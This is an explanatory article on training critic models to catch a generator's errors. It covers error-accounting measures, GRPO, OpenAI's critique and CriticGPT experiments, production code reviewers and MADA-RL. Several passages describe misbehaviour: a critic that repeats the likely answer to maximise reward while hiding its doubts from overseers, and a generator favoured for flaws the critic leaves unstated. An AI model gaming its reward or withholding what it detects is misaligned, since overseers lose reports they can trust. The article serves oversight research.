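# Training critic models to catch a generator's errors instead of repeating its answers

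## What a critic model is, and how it can score well without catching errors

A critic model is a language model that examines an answer from another model, called the generator, and either describes what is wrong with it or writes a better answer to replace it. Some set-ups add a judge, a person or model that reads the answer and any critique and makes the final decision. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a strong generator proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution earns a reward.

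Much of the interest in critics comes from a problem called scalable oversight. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the problem of giving models effective feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes it as supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. The problem matters for training because developers often train models on human ratings, and nobody spots every bug in a large codebase or every false statement in a long essay. OpenAI has warned that models may therefore learn to produce work that looks good but contains errors people keep missing. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues expected that even seasoned experts would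 soon be unable to catch such errors reliably.

Errors are harder to find when a model produces a large volume of work. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, and it withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. Finding a sign error among that many manuscripts is slow, but confirming it is fairly quick once somebody points to the line. The case for critics depends on this difference. Saunders and colleagues explicitly assume that judging the critic's help is easier than judging the original work, as when a programmer confirms a reported bug faster than they could have found it.

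None of this works if the critic merely echoes the generator, and a critic that does so can still post a respectable score.

### Three jobs that share a name

Researchers use "critic" for models that do quite different jobs. One is to judge whether an answer is right or wrong, flawed or sound. Another is to explain a fault in words so that a person or the generator can act on it. A third is to read one or more answers and write a new one.

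Saunders and colleagues trained their models to judge, critique and revise answers as separate tasks. In one example, the generator had to summarize the setting of a story and wrote that it takes place in a medieval kingdom. The verdict was that this answer had a flaw, and the written critique was that it should mention that the setting is a video game. The revised answer placed the medieval kingdom inside Minecraft. Another task was to check whether the fault reported in a critique is valid and worth reporting. This check is needed because the model had to produce a critique even when the answer was perfect.

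What an experiment can show about a critic depends on which model writes the new answer. In *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the critic writes feedback and the generator writes the revision, called a refinement below. A good critique can then fail to improve the answer because the generator ignores it or makes an error in the revision. In *The Majority is not always right* (2025), a model called AggLM reads several candidate solutions and writes the final answer itself, without having to explain any fault separately. AggLM might have found the mistake in the candidates, solved the problem afresh, or picked the candidate it preferred, and the final answer would look the same in each case.

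The three jobs also differ in how easily a training program can score them. Given the ground truth (the known correct answer), a program can mark a verdict or a new answer automatically, but it cannot mark a paragraph explaining where a proof goes wrong. Someone has to read the paragraph, or the experimenters must use a proxy for its quality, such as whether the refinement is correct.

### One hundred problems

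Suppose several generators answer 100 problems, and their most common answer is right on 70 and wrong on 30. ("Consensus" can mean the accuracy of the most common answer, as here, or the generators' average accuracy, which can differ.) Three critics then review the most common answer to each problem.

Suppose a generator's most common answer is right on 70 of 100 questions, and three critics review those answers. The first always repeats the most common answer, so it scores 70% without correcting any errors. The second writes new answers. It fixes 12 of the 30 errors but breaks 8 of the 70 right answers, so it gets 70 + 12 − 8 = 74 right. The third only gives verdicts and marks every answer wrong, so it flags all 30 errors but also raises 70 false alarms.

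Describing the difference takes several measures:

- **Correction rate** is the share of wrong answers that end up right after the critic has acted.
- **Damage rate** is the share of right answers that end up wrong.
- **Detection accuracy** is how often the critic's verdict matches the truth.
- **Recall** is the share of the actual errors that the critic flags.
- **Precision** is the share of its flags that point at actual errors.

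In the table, a repeated answer counts as a verdict of "right" and a changed answer counts as a verdict of "wrong". The middle column assumes the critic changed only the 20 answers just mentioned.

| Measure | Repeats the most common answer | Fixes 12, breaks 8 | Objects to everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 70% | 74% | no new answers |
| Correction rate | 0 of 30 (0%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | no new answers |
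| Damage rate | 0 of 70 (0%) | 8 of 70 (11%) | no new answers |
| Detection accuracy | 70% | 74% | 30% |
| Recall | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Precision | undefined, no flags | 12 of 20 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

The repeating critic also scores 70% on detection accuracy, though it finds no errors. A critic can get perfect recall just by objecting to every answer. It can also flag a wrong answer but replace it with another wrong one. If the middle critic did this with 10 more of the 30 errors, its recall would rise from 40% to 73%, but its correction rate would not change.

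The last column has blanks because, as Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption*, a critic that only gives verdicts leaves the generator's answer unchanged. Such a critic has false alarms and missed errors but no correction rate or damage rate, since those two rates require an answer both before and after the critique.

Final accuracy follows from the two rates and the starting accuracy. *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026) gives the formula, here with $a_0$ for accuracy before the critic acts, $a_1$ for accuracy afterwards, $r$ for the correction rate and $d$ for the damage rate:

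$$a_1 = a_0(1-d) + (1-a_0)\,r$$

In the example, the final score is 0.70 × (1 − 8/70) + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.62 + 0.12 = 0.74. The number of errors the critic corrected and the number of right answers it made wrong can't be worked out from the final score alone. A critic would also score 74% if it corrected 4 answers and damaged none, or if it corrected all 30 errors and damaged 26 right answers. It would score 70% if it repeated every answer, or if it corrected 15 and damaged 15 others.

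Published results can leave a model's correction rate unknown. Reitich reexamined an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school arithmetic problems and fell from 191 correct to 183. GPT-4 may have corrected none of the nine wrong answers and made 8 right answers wrong, or corrected all nine and made 17 right answers wrong. The correction rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%. In another version of the experiment, GPT-4 revised only the answers known to be wrong and reached 195 correct. It had no chance to make right answers wrong, so it must have corrected exactly four.

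The same accuracy can also hide different behaviour in practice. *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* compared raw reviews with "scoped" ones, which leave out some of the reviewer's claims of error. Raw reviews repaired more wrong answers in every group of problems, including five against one in the main pilot, while scoped reviews damaged no right answers. Final accuracy differed by at most one question, so the totals alone would not have revealed these differences. The counts are tiny and don't establish that the two methods are equally good.

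How much damage a critic can afford depends on how good the generator already is. Reitich derives the break-even condition from the same accounting. The critic raises accuracy only if

$$r > \frac{a_0}{1-a_0}\,d$$

At a starting accuracy of 75%, the correction rate must be more than 3 times the damage rate for accuracy to improve, and at 95% it must be more than 19 times. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) explains that a good generator leaves many right answers to damage and few wrong ones to repair. The middle critic in the example, with a correction rate of 40% and a damage rate of 11%, helps any generator that starts below about 78%. If the generator starts at 95% and the critic's rates stay the same, accuracy drops to about 86%.

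How much a critic seems to improve on the generators also depends on which answers its score is compared with. Reitich had two models solve 500 arithmetic problems alone, and then again after reading each other's worked solutions. Mistral rose from 34.6% to 85.2%, correcting 263 of its 327 wrong answers. But Llama 3.2, whose solutions Mistral read, had scored 83.8% alone, so Mistral could have made nearly the same gain by copying. Llama 3.2 fell to 67.4% after reading Mistral's solutions. Reitich did not test why the models changed their answers, and neither model was told to criticize anything. Still, a critic should be compared with the answers it read, and specifically with the most common one when it read several. If the generators in the 100-problem example average 62% individually, the repeating critic scores 8 points higher than a typical generator but no higher than a simple vote.

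### The same measures on real problems

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, ran an experiment similar to the worked example. The generator, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three critics then reviewed the same answers without seeing the ground truth. Each critic either accepted an answer or rejected it with a written critique, and the generator revised each rejected answer once.

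| Critic | Errors flagged, of 48 | Right answers rejected, of 52 | Corrected | Damaged | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% |
| The generator itself | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64% |

The weakest critic, which could solve almost none of the problems, accepted nearly everything. Like the repeating critic in the example, it changed no answers, and it doubled the number of tokens (the chunks of text that models process) used. The generator reviewing its own work had the best recall, 85%, but only 69% precision, and its 6-point gain could have been due to chance. The gpt-oss-20b critic caught fewer errors, but 27 of its 28 objections were right, and its 12-point gain was statistically significant.

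The low damage in the middle row is misleading. The self-reviewing model rejected 18 right answers, but the generator kept 15 of them and changed the other 3 to wrong answers. A generator that changed its answers more readily after a rejection would have finished below the 52% it started with. The damage rate therefore depends on both the critic and the generator, and a generator that rarely changes its answers can make a bad critic look safe.

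This was a small pilot with one generator, and details of its setup could affect the ranking. Tanveer showed the critics only the last 2,000 characters of each solution to stay within a provider's rate limit. Of the reviews from gpt-oss-20b, 16% were unreadable and counted as acceptances, so its recall may be understated. The two better critics did not differ significantly in final accuracy, but the difference in false rejections, 18 against 1, is much harder to attribute to chance.

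### How reinforcement learning trains a critic

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to how well its own outputs score. For a critic that writes new answers, one round goes like this:

1. The critic receives a problem together with the generators' answers and produces several outputs.
2. A scoring rule gives each output a reward, for instance 1 if the final answer matches the ground truth and 0 if it does not.
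3. The training program subtracts a baseline from each reward. What remains is the advantage.
4. The program changes the model's parameters so that outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes the last step as a product:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$$

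Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $q$ for the prompt, $o$ for the output and $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ for the probability of that output given the prompt. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to move the parameters to make the output more likely. The advantage $A$ sets the size of the move, and its sign determines whether the move makes the output more or less likely.

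A baseline is a typical reward that is subtracted from each actual reward to reduce noise in training. Without one, if every reward is 0 or 1, training makes every right answer more likely, including answers to problems the model always gets right. With one, each update depends on how much the reward differs from the typical reward. The textbook also notes that a baseline that does not depend on the sampled output leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged, so on average it does not change what the model learns.

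GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is the method behind many of the critics described here. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and takes as its baseline the average reward of all outputs sampled for the same prompt. (Older methods use a second network to predict the reward. Reinforcement learning researchers call that network a critic as well, but it has nothing to do with critics that read answers.) For output $i$ in a group with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage is

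$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose we sample the critic four times on one of the 30 problems where the most common answer is wrong, and it finds the right answer once and repeats the wrong one three times. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct output gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each repetition gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The exact values depend on a convention, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Software that divides by G − 1 when it computes the standard deviation gives 1.5 and −0.5. Some researchers don't divide by the standard deviation, which leaves 0.75 and −0.25. Whether to divide hardly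 matters with four samples. With 64, the number *DeepSeekMath* used, a single correct output gets an advantage of 7.9 with the division and 0.98 without it. Correct outputs may well be that rare on problems where the generators agree on a wrong answer.

So far this rewards correction, but the signal exists only because one of the four outputs was different. When all outputs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, a weakness of GRPO that *RePO* (2025) describes. This happens in every group once a critic always repeats the most common answer. It gets four rewards of 1 on each of the 70 problems and four rewards of 0 on each of the other 30. The rewards no longer change the critic, so it stays at 70%. *MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the generators' average accuracy on the problem instead of the group's average reward, aiming to reward correction and not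 imitation.

The reward can push a critic towards repeating the most common answer even if the critic still varies its answers. Suppose it estimates a probability $w$ that the most common answer is wrong, and that when that answer is wrong, its own alternative is right with probability $q$. Repeating the common answer has an expected reward of $1-w$. Giving the alternative has an expected reward of $wq$, because departing from a right answer always loses the point. With $q$ at 40%, the correction rate from the example, the alternative has the higher expected reward only when $w$ is above 71%. A critic that is 60% sure the answer is wrong therefore maximizes its reward by repeating it, and anyone relying on that critic for oversight won't learn of its doubt.

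## Critics that help human reviewers: OpenAI's experiments on summaries and code

OpenAI's early critics wrote critiques for people to read, not final answers for a program to score, so they had no incentive to repeat a likely answer. The idea goes back to proposals from 2018, including debate, in which two models argue in front of a human judge, and recursive reward modeling, in which people evaluate a new model with help from models they have already trained. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues tested a much simpler method, in which a model points out flaws in an answer and a person judges the criticism.

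### Critiques of summaries

The generator had to summarize one aspect of a text, such as what a news article reports about measures against the coronavirus. Labelers contracted by OpenAI wrote more than 6,000 questions asking for such summaries and answered them. They then read the generator's summaries and wrote critiques, each pointing out a single flaw. About 15,000 of these critiques went into the training data.

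The critic learned to imitate critiques written by people through supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to make its training text more probable. This training doesn't reward the critic for catching flaws that labelers tend to miss, and Saunders and colleagues thought their model was unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. The critic can still help, because any one labeler overlooks flaws that another would have noticed.

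To measure how much the model's critiques helped, the researchers gave labelers a long passage and a summary and asked for as many critiques as they could think of. In the assisted condition, labelers also saw up to eight critiques from the model, with the most promising at the top, and could adopt one with a click and then edit it. The model wrote some of the summaries. Labelers wrote the others, either as well as they could or with a flaw they had deliberately hidden.

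Labelers found about 50% more flaws when a critic model assisted them. When they reviewed model-written summaries without help, they criticized 54% of them and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With help, they criticized 78%, and the average rating fell to 4.9. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but labelers also found more major and critical ones.

Labelers might have listed more critiques with help because they accepted bad suggestions, and they edited only 15% of the suggestions they used. The deliberately misleading summaries are a better test than the number of critiques, because their writers had recorded the hidden flaw. Labelers found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers also judged whether each critique was valid. The valid share barely changed, from 73% without help to 71% with it, while the number of valid critiques per summary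 rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

Labelers found more flaws with help, but they still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. It also isn't clear that finding more flaws leads to better decisions. In an earlier experiment, the researchers asked labelers to choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with the combined view of five labelers. Human-written critiques made a single labeler significantly more accurate. The model's critiques produced only a small gain that could have been noise, and the researchers dropped the set-up because it needed too much labeling to show an effect.

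### Flaws a model can detect but does not state

Saunders and colleagues used the same model to write summaries, estimate whether a summary had a flaw (called discrimination), and write critiques. They wanted to know whether the model could detect flaws that it did not state, because a labeler who relies on critiques benefits only from the flaws they mention.

They compared the three abilities by using each one to pick an answer:

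- For generation, take a single answer from the model.
- For discrimination, sample two answers, have the model estimate how likely each is to contain a flaw, and keep the one with the lower estimate.
- For critique, sample two answers and have the model criticize each. A person then rates how serious the faults are, and the answer with the less serious fault wins.

Labelers then judged the quality of the answers each method selected. One measure was how often the selected answer beat an ordinary answer from the same model, with a tie counting as half a win. Generation scores 50% by definition. A perfect selector scores 75%, because half the time the ordinary answer is the one it selected and the two tie, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. If discrimination scored 65% and critique 60%, the gap between them would be 5 points.

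Both discrimination and critique generally beat plain generation, so the critiques carried useful information about quality. The researchers had hoped critique would catch up with discrimination as models became more capable, but on summaries the gap stayed about the same across five models. Larger models did write more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticize. Results on four artificial tasks were mixed. Discrimination was ahead on logic puzzles, while critique was ahead on addition and reading comprehension. As models grew, critique may have improved relative to discrimination on most of these tasks, but the reverse happened on reading comprehension.

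Saunders and colleagues did not establish why there was no common trend, but they offered several reasons why the gap might depend on the task. A discriminator can use clues that would make no sense as a critique. For example, it might recognize a labeler's writing style and predict flaws because that labeler's summaries tend to have them. When critiquing, the model can propose faults it has little confidence in because a person checks each one, which helps most on simple tasks. Another problem with the summary task was that the ground truth came from labelers, who had missed many flaws in the assistance experiment.

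The researchers again used the misleading summaries for a test that did not depend on labelers noticing flaws. They paired each with an honest summary and checked whether the model could tell which was which. The model wrote several critiques of each summary and predicted how helpful each critique would be, and the highest prediction was taken as a sign of a flaw. Accuracy improved with more critiques but appeared to level off below what the model achieved by estimating the probability of a flaw directly.

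This suggests that models have information about flaws that does not reach the reader. If people rate answers with the help of critiques, training does not penalise the generator for flaws that the critic leaves out and the person misses, and it can favour answers with those flaws.

Relying on the discriminator's estimate instead might not solve the problem, because a bare probability gives a person nothing to check and depends on the training labels. Saunders and colleagues imagined a common security hole that nobody has discovered yet. People would label the affected code as safe, and the discriminator would learn to classify it that way. A critic might still point out the hole, and a person could then confirm it.

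McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained discriminators to tell whether code contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, their critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. This suggests that a discriminator's score is a poor upper limit on what a critic can find.

### How CriticGPT learned from inserted bugs

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained a critic for code instead of summaries, using reinforcement learning instead of imitation. The critic, CriticGPT, was a model from the GPT-4 family. It read a question and an answer containing Python code, quoted the parts of the answer it identified as faulty, and commented on each. In one example, the code was supposed to block access to files outside a particular folder, but it only checked whether a file's path began with the folder's name. CriticGPT found that someone could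 bypass the check by giving another folder a name that began the same way.

Training went as follows:

1. Contractors edited code from ChatGPT to insert subtle bugs. After each one, they described the bug as if they had just caught it in a review.
2. Models wrote several critiques of the altered code.
3. The same contractor compared three of these critiques with one assembled from their own bug descriptions. They rated whether each critique caught the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, made trivial complaints or reported problems that did not exist, and they gave each an overall score.
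4. The researchers trained a reward model, a model that predicts how people would rank critiques.
5. They used the reward model's predictions as the reward for CriticGPT. The method was PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older relative of GRPO.

Contractors also had access to a critic, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both researchers and critics to find.

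Inserting bugs helps because many ordinary answers have no serious fault, so critiques of them teach a critic little about finding one. When an answer has a fault, the person comparing critiques may not know about it, and may prefer the critique that reads better or be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint is correct. A contractor who has just inserted a bug knows at least one thing that a good critique must mention. Contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a known bug to refer to. Critics trained without any altered code did much worse in automated tests on both inserted and natural bugs.

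The inserted bugs also remove the reward for agreeing with the generator. Most of the training examples contained a bug, so a critic that approved everything would have ranked badly almost every time. The risk is now in the other direction. A critic that makes many claims is more likely to hit the planted bug, and it is also more likely to invent problems. The reward model only predicts what contractors will prefer, so a convincing false alarm could still earn a high reward. (DeepSeekMath-V2 instead rewards only faults that turn out to be real.)

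### Searching for a more thorough critique

After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT's claims were more often correct, but on natural bugs its critiques could be less complete than those of ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, which runs each time the critic reviews an answer.

The program starts a critique by inserting the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to quote some part of the answer and comment on it. It samples four continuations, and the reward model picks the best two. The program then opens a new quotation at the end of each and samples four more continuations per critique. After four rounds it has 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques, and it keeps the one with the highest value of

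$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the search favours longer critiques. Suppose one critique has a reward model score of 1.0 and comments on three passages, while another scores 0.8 and comments on five. With $\lambda$ at 0.05, the shorter critique ranks higher, at 1.15 to 1.05. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the longer one does, at 1.8 to 1.6. A developer can choose between thoroughness and fewer invented problems without training the critic again. In the main experiments, CriticGPT used a middle value of $\lambda$ and made four comments per critique on average.

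Nobody knows which setting is best for training. To find out, McAleese and colleagues would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings at each setting, train a model on each set, and compare the results. They considered this too expensive.

### Results on inserted and natural bugs

The researchers tested critiques on two sets of bugs. The first contained inserted bugs that they had held out of training. The second contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and a contractor had already noticed during ordinary rating work. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find. The natural bugs were more realistic, but that set necessarily excludes any bugs that people had overlooked.

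On inserted bugs, both CriticGPT and ChatGPT caught substantially more than the contractors did, and contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to people writing fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They also thought it was surely possible to find people who would beat the models. CriticGPT's training also helped. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT on these bugs, even when CriticGPT ran without the search.

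The preferences on natural bugs were weaker.

| Comparison on natural bugs | First one preferred | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT alone over a person alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| A person with CriticGPT over a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

The best-known result, a preference rate of 63%, is reported for two different comparisons. The abstract of the paper by McAleese and colleagues gives it for model critiques against human critiques, while OpenAI's web page about the project, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives it for CriticGPT against ChatGPT. These figures show that both are correct, because the two rates happen to round to the same number. The page opens with a looser claim, that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The 60% is how often a second contractor preferred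 the assisted critique, and does not measure how many more bugs people found.

In the human-critic teams, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could edit them. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but rarely added their own. The teams' critiques were much more complete than those of people working alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's. The teams invented fewer problems than CriticGPT but more than people working alone.

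The person in the team therefore helped mainly by removing false claims. The preference rates show no further benefit. When raters compared each critique with an unassisted person's, they chose the team's slightly less often than CriticGPT's, though the difference is within the margin of error.

CriticGPT also found errors that people had missed. The researchers ran a version without the search on a large sample of ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer together with the critique, and in 24% of cases said that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so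 the two percentages describe different groups. Some reviewers may also have believed false claims in the critiques. OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after reading about an invented bug.

In the test with the clearest ground truth, McAleese and colleagues paired two solutions to each of a set of difficult programming contest problems, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was which without running the code. An early critic's comments on both solutions did not help them significantly. The researchers suspected an imbalance in effort, because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution but sampled only one critique for each solution. As with the summaries, it was easier to show that people produced better critiques than that they made better decisions.

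All these tests used short code. None involved projects with multiple files, and the researchers did not study bugs spread over many lines. They also did not train a generator on the assisted ratings, so they could only assume that catching more bugs would lead to a better generator. They noted that it might not, because a critic can introduce consistent biases of its own into the ratings.

### Critics in everyday use

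By late 2025 OpenAI was using a critic to review its own code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this reviewer, which is built into Codex, the company's coding system. It reads each pull request, a set of changes that a programmer or model proposes for a codebase. Maja Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT, and the team said that research shaped its methods. But CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was given only a question and an answer, while the new reviewer can open the rest of the codebase and run code. In tests with GPT-5, this access helped the reviewer find more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

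At OpenAI, 52.7% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests lead the author to change the code. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. Outside OpenAI, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day by October 2025, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

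The team deliberately accepted somewhat lower recall to get higher precision. A developer has to check every comment, and one who keeps finding false alarms will stop using the tool, in which case it catches nothing. Trębacz and colleagues expressed the value of a comment as

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where each $C$ is a cost. Suppose that checking a comment takes an hour, a false alarm wastes another two, and fixing a real bug early saves ten. The comment is then worth posting if it has more than a 25% chance of being right. If the fix saves only one hour, the comment is never worth posting. If it saves 100 hours, a 3% chance is enough. The formula therefore does not favour silence about severe bugs, even doubtful ones. How cautious the reviewer should be depends largely on what a false alarm really costs,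 including the loss of the developer's trust.

OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it uses automated checks to train models that write code. No developer has to read the warnings, so OpenAI can make the checks oversensitive to catch as many errors as possible.

Anthropic has also put precision first. In March 2026, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced a system in which several agents look for bugs in parallel and then try to weed out false positives. The share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The system could not approve pull requests at the time, but Anthropic has since automated some approvals, according to its deputy security chief, Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. The agents must now write a proof that each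 finding is valid, and some codebases still require human approval.

In an independent study, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, covering 16 AI reviewers and the period up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. The lower AI figure doesn't contradict OpenAI's 52.7%, because the study counted adopted suggestions across many tools and projects, while OpenAI counted any code change in response to its own reviewer. It does show that OpenAI's figure is weak evidence about AI reviewers in general.

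None of these rates is the same as precision, because a developer may ignore or postpone acting on a correct comment, or follow a mistaken one. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to assess the reviewer's comments found it hard to judge code they did not maintain. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk with the same title as the post, Trębacz recalled dismissing comments on old code and realizing only after an hour's work that the reviewer had been right.

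### The errors that usage data leaves out

Comments and reactions can at best show how good the reviewer's objections are. Calculating recall also requires knowing how many errors the reviewer missed, and a missed error produces no comment to react to. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, the company's reviewer gives actionable feedback in 71% of its reviews and leaves no comments in the other 29%, on the principle that "silence is better than noise". A developer who gets no comments can't tell from that alone whether the code is sound or the reviewer missed a bug.

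Developers may still treat a lack of comments from the reviewer as approval, and Trębacz had already seen people begin to rely on it in this way. OpenAI watches for this by tracking how many problems surface after a change has gone through. Trębacz and colleagues reported fewer cases in which accepted code later needed a bug fix. This is the most relevant evidence they had, but they gave no numbers.

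OpenAI measured the reviewer's recall on a set of known bugs. It found a large share of the severe ones while using a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. It did worse on code written by Codex than on code written by people. But the test included only bugs that an earlier reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed. It therefore left out any bug the earlier reviewer missed, and a new reviewer built by the same company may well miss those bugs too.

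Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported a retrospective analysis of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. Automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them. Every bug in the analysis had got past the company's existing checks, so these were hard cases and also the ones where an additional reviewer is most useful.

Independent benchmarks measure recall by giving reviewers real code changes with a known bug. The results vary widely:

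| Benchmark | Known bugs | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) | defects in pull requests | about a third for the best systems |
| *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) | bugs people found before a change was accepted | 79.6% for the best system |
| Same benchmark | bugs people found afterwards | 64.2% for the best system |
| Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* | security holes | 32.5% to 78.1% across eight models |

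The percentages are not directly comparable because the benchmarks use different bugs and reviewers. For example, two of the reviewers in *CR-Bench-v2* could not run code or use tools. But within *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, the best system did worse on the bugs that people had missed the first time.

*CR-Bench-v2* also contains the clearest example of how usage data can mislead. A company that looked only at developers' reactions would have considered Google's Gemini Code Assist a good reviewer, because its comments were useful 78.0% of the time, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. Yang and colleagues measured how much caution can reduce recall. OpenAI's Codex Security, a set-up for security reviews, found 8.3 percentage points fewer of the vulnerabilities, mostly because it abstained. A comparable set-up from Anthropic found 7.7 points more, at a higher price.

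Reviewers also miss some types of error more often than others. In an earlier version of the benchmark, *CR-Bench* (2026), none of the four reviewers found any of the memory defects, which usually show up only when the program runs.

Planted errors offer another way to count misses, as in the training of CriticGPT. OpenAI tested its reviewer on code changes that broke a project's own rules, such as a ban on renaming something that other programs depend on. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, reported that the reviewer found 58.3% of the problems it was required to find by default and 98% when it was given the project's rules in writing. Many of the default misses therefore came from missing information rather than weak reasoning. The 98% figure applies only to violations of written rules.

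Anthropic also plants errors. According to Clinton, its security team tries to slip malicious changes past new AI reviewers, which must post their comments for human approval until they have earned trust. People also recheck a sample of the changes that AI reviewers approved, with more attention to the risky ones. Unlike developers' reactions, these rechecks can uncover errors the reviewer missed. Clinton did not report how many such errors the rechecks have uncovered.

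## Scoring a critic against the generators' accuracy: MADA-RL

OpenAI relied on contractors to plant bugs and compare critiques when it trained CriticGPT. Math problems with known answers allow a cheaper method, because a program can check the critic's answer. In July 2026, Pulici and colleagues from Bosch and three universities described one such method, MADA-RL (multi-agent debate-aware reinforcement learning). It scores a critic's answer, then subtracts the accuracy of the generators whose answers the critic read. The aim is for critics to improve on the generators "rather than to merely reproduce a correct answer".

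Subtracting the generators' accuracy does not increase the reward for correcting an answer relative to the reward for repeating it. It could still affect the results of training, but the experiments provide only weak evidence that it helps.

### Training and testing the critics

Every generator and critic starts as a copy of the same small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has about 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers left those parameters alone and trained a LoRA adapter for each copy, a small set of extra parameters that changes how the model behaves. The six adapters have 110 million parameters between them. Training went as follows:

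1. Three generators learned to solve mathematics problems with ordinary GRPO, each on its own set of 7,500 problems.
2. The trained generators answered the training problems, and a program recorded what share of the three answers to each problem was right. This share, $\text{acc}_G$, can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.
3. Three critics trained on prompts that contained a problem and all three answers. For each prompt, the critic wrote four updated answers, and the program scored each one.

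In tests, the generators answer a new problem, and each critic reads the three answers and writes its own. The reported accuracy is the average over the three critics, with no final vote.

Pulici and colleagues call this a debate, although the critics don't argue with anyone. Each critic sees the generators' answers, presented as opinions from other agents, and the prompt "can you give an updated answer to the question?" The critic isn't told to judge the answers or name a fault. So, as with AggLM, we can't tell from a corrected answer whether the critic found the mistake.

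### The advantage formula

The advantage of a critic's output is

$$A = 2\,(R_{\text{acc}} - \text{acc}_G) + R_{\text{len}}$$

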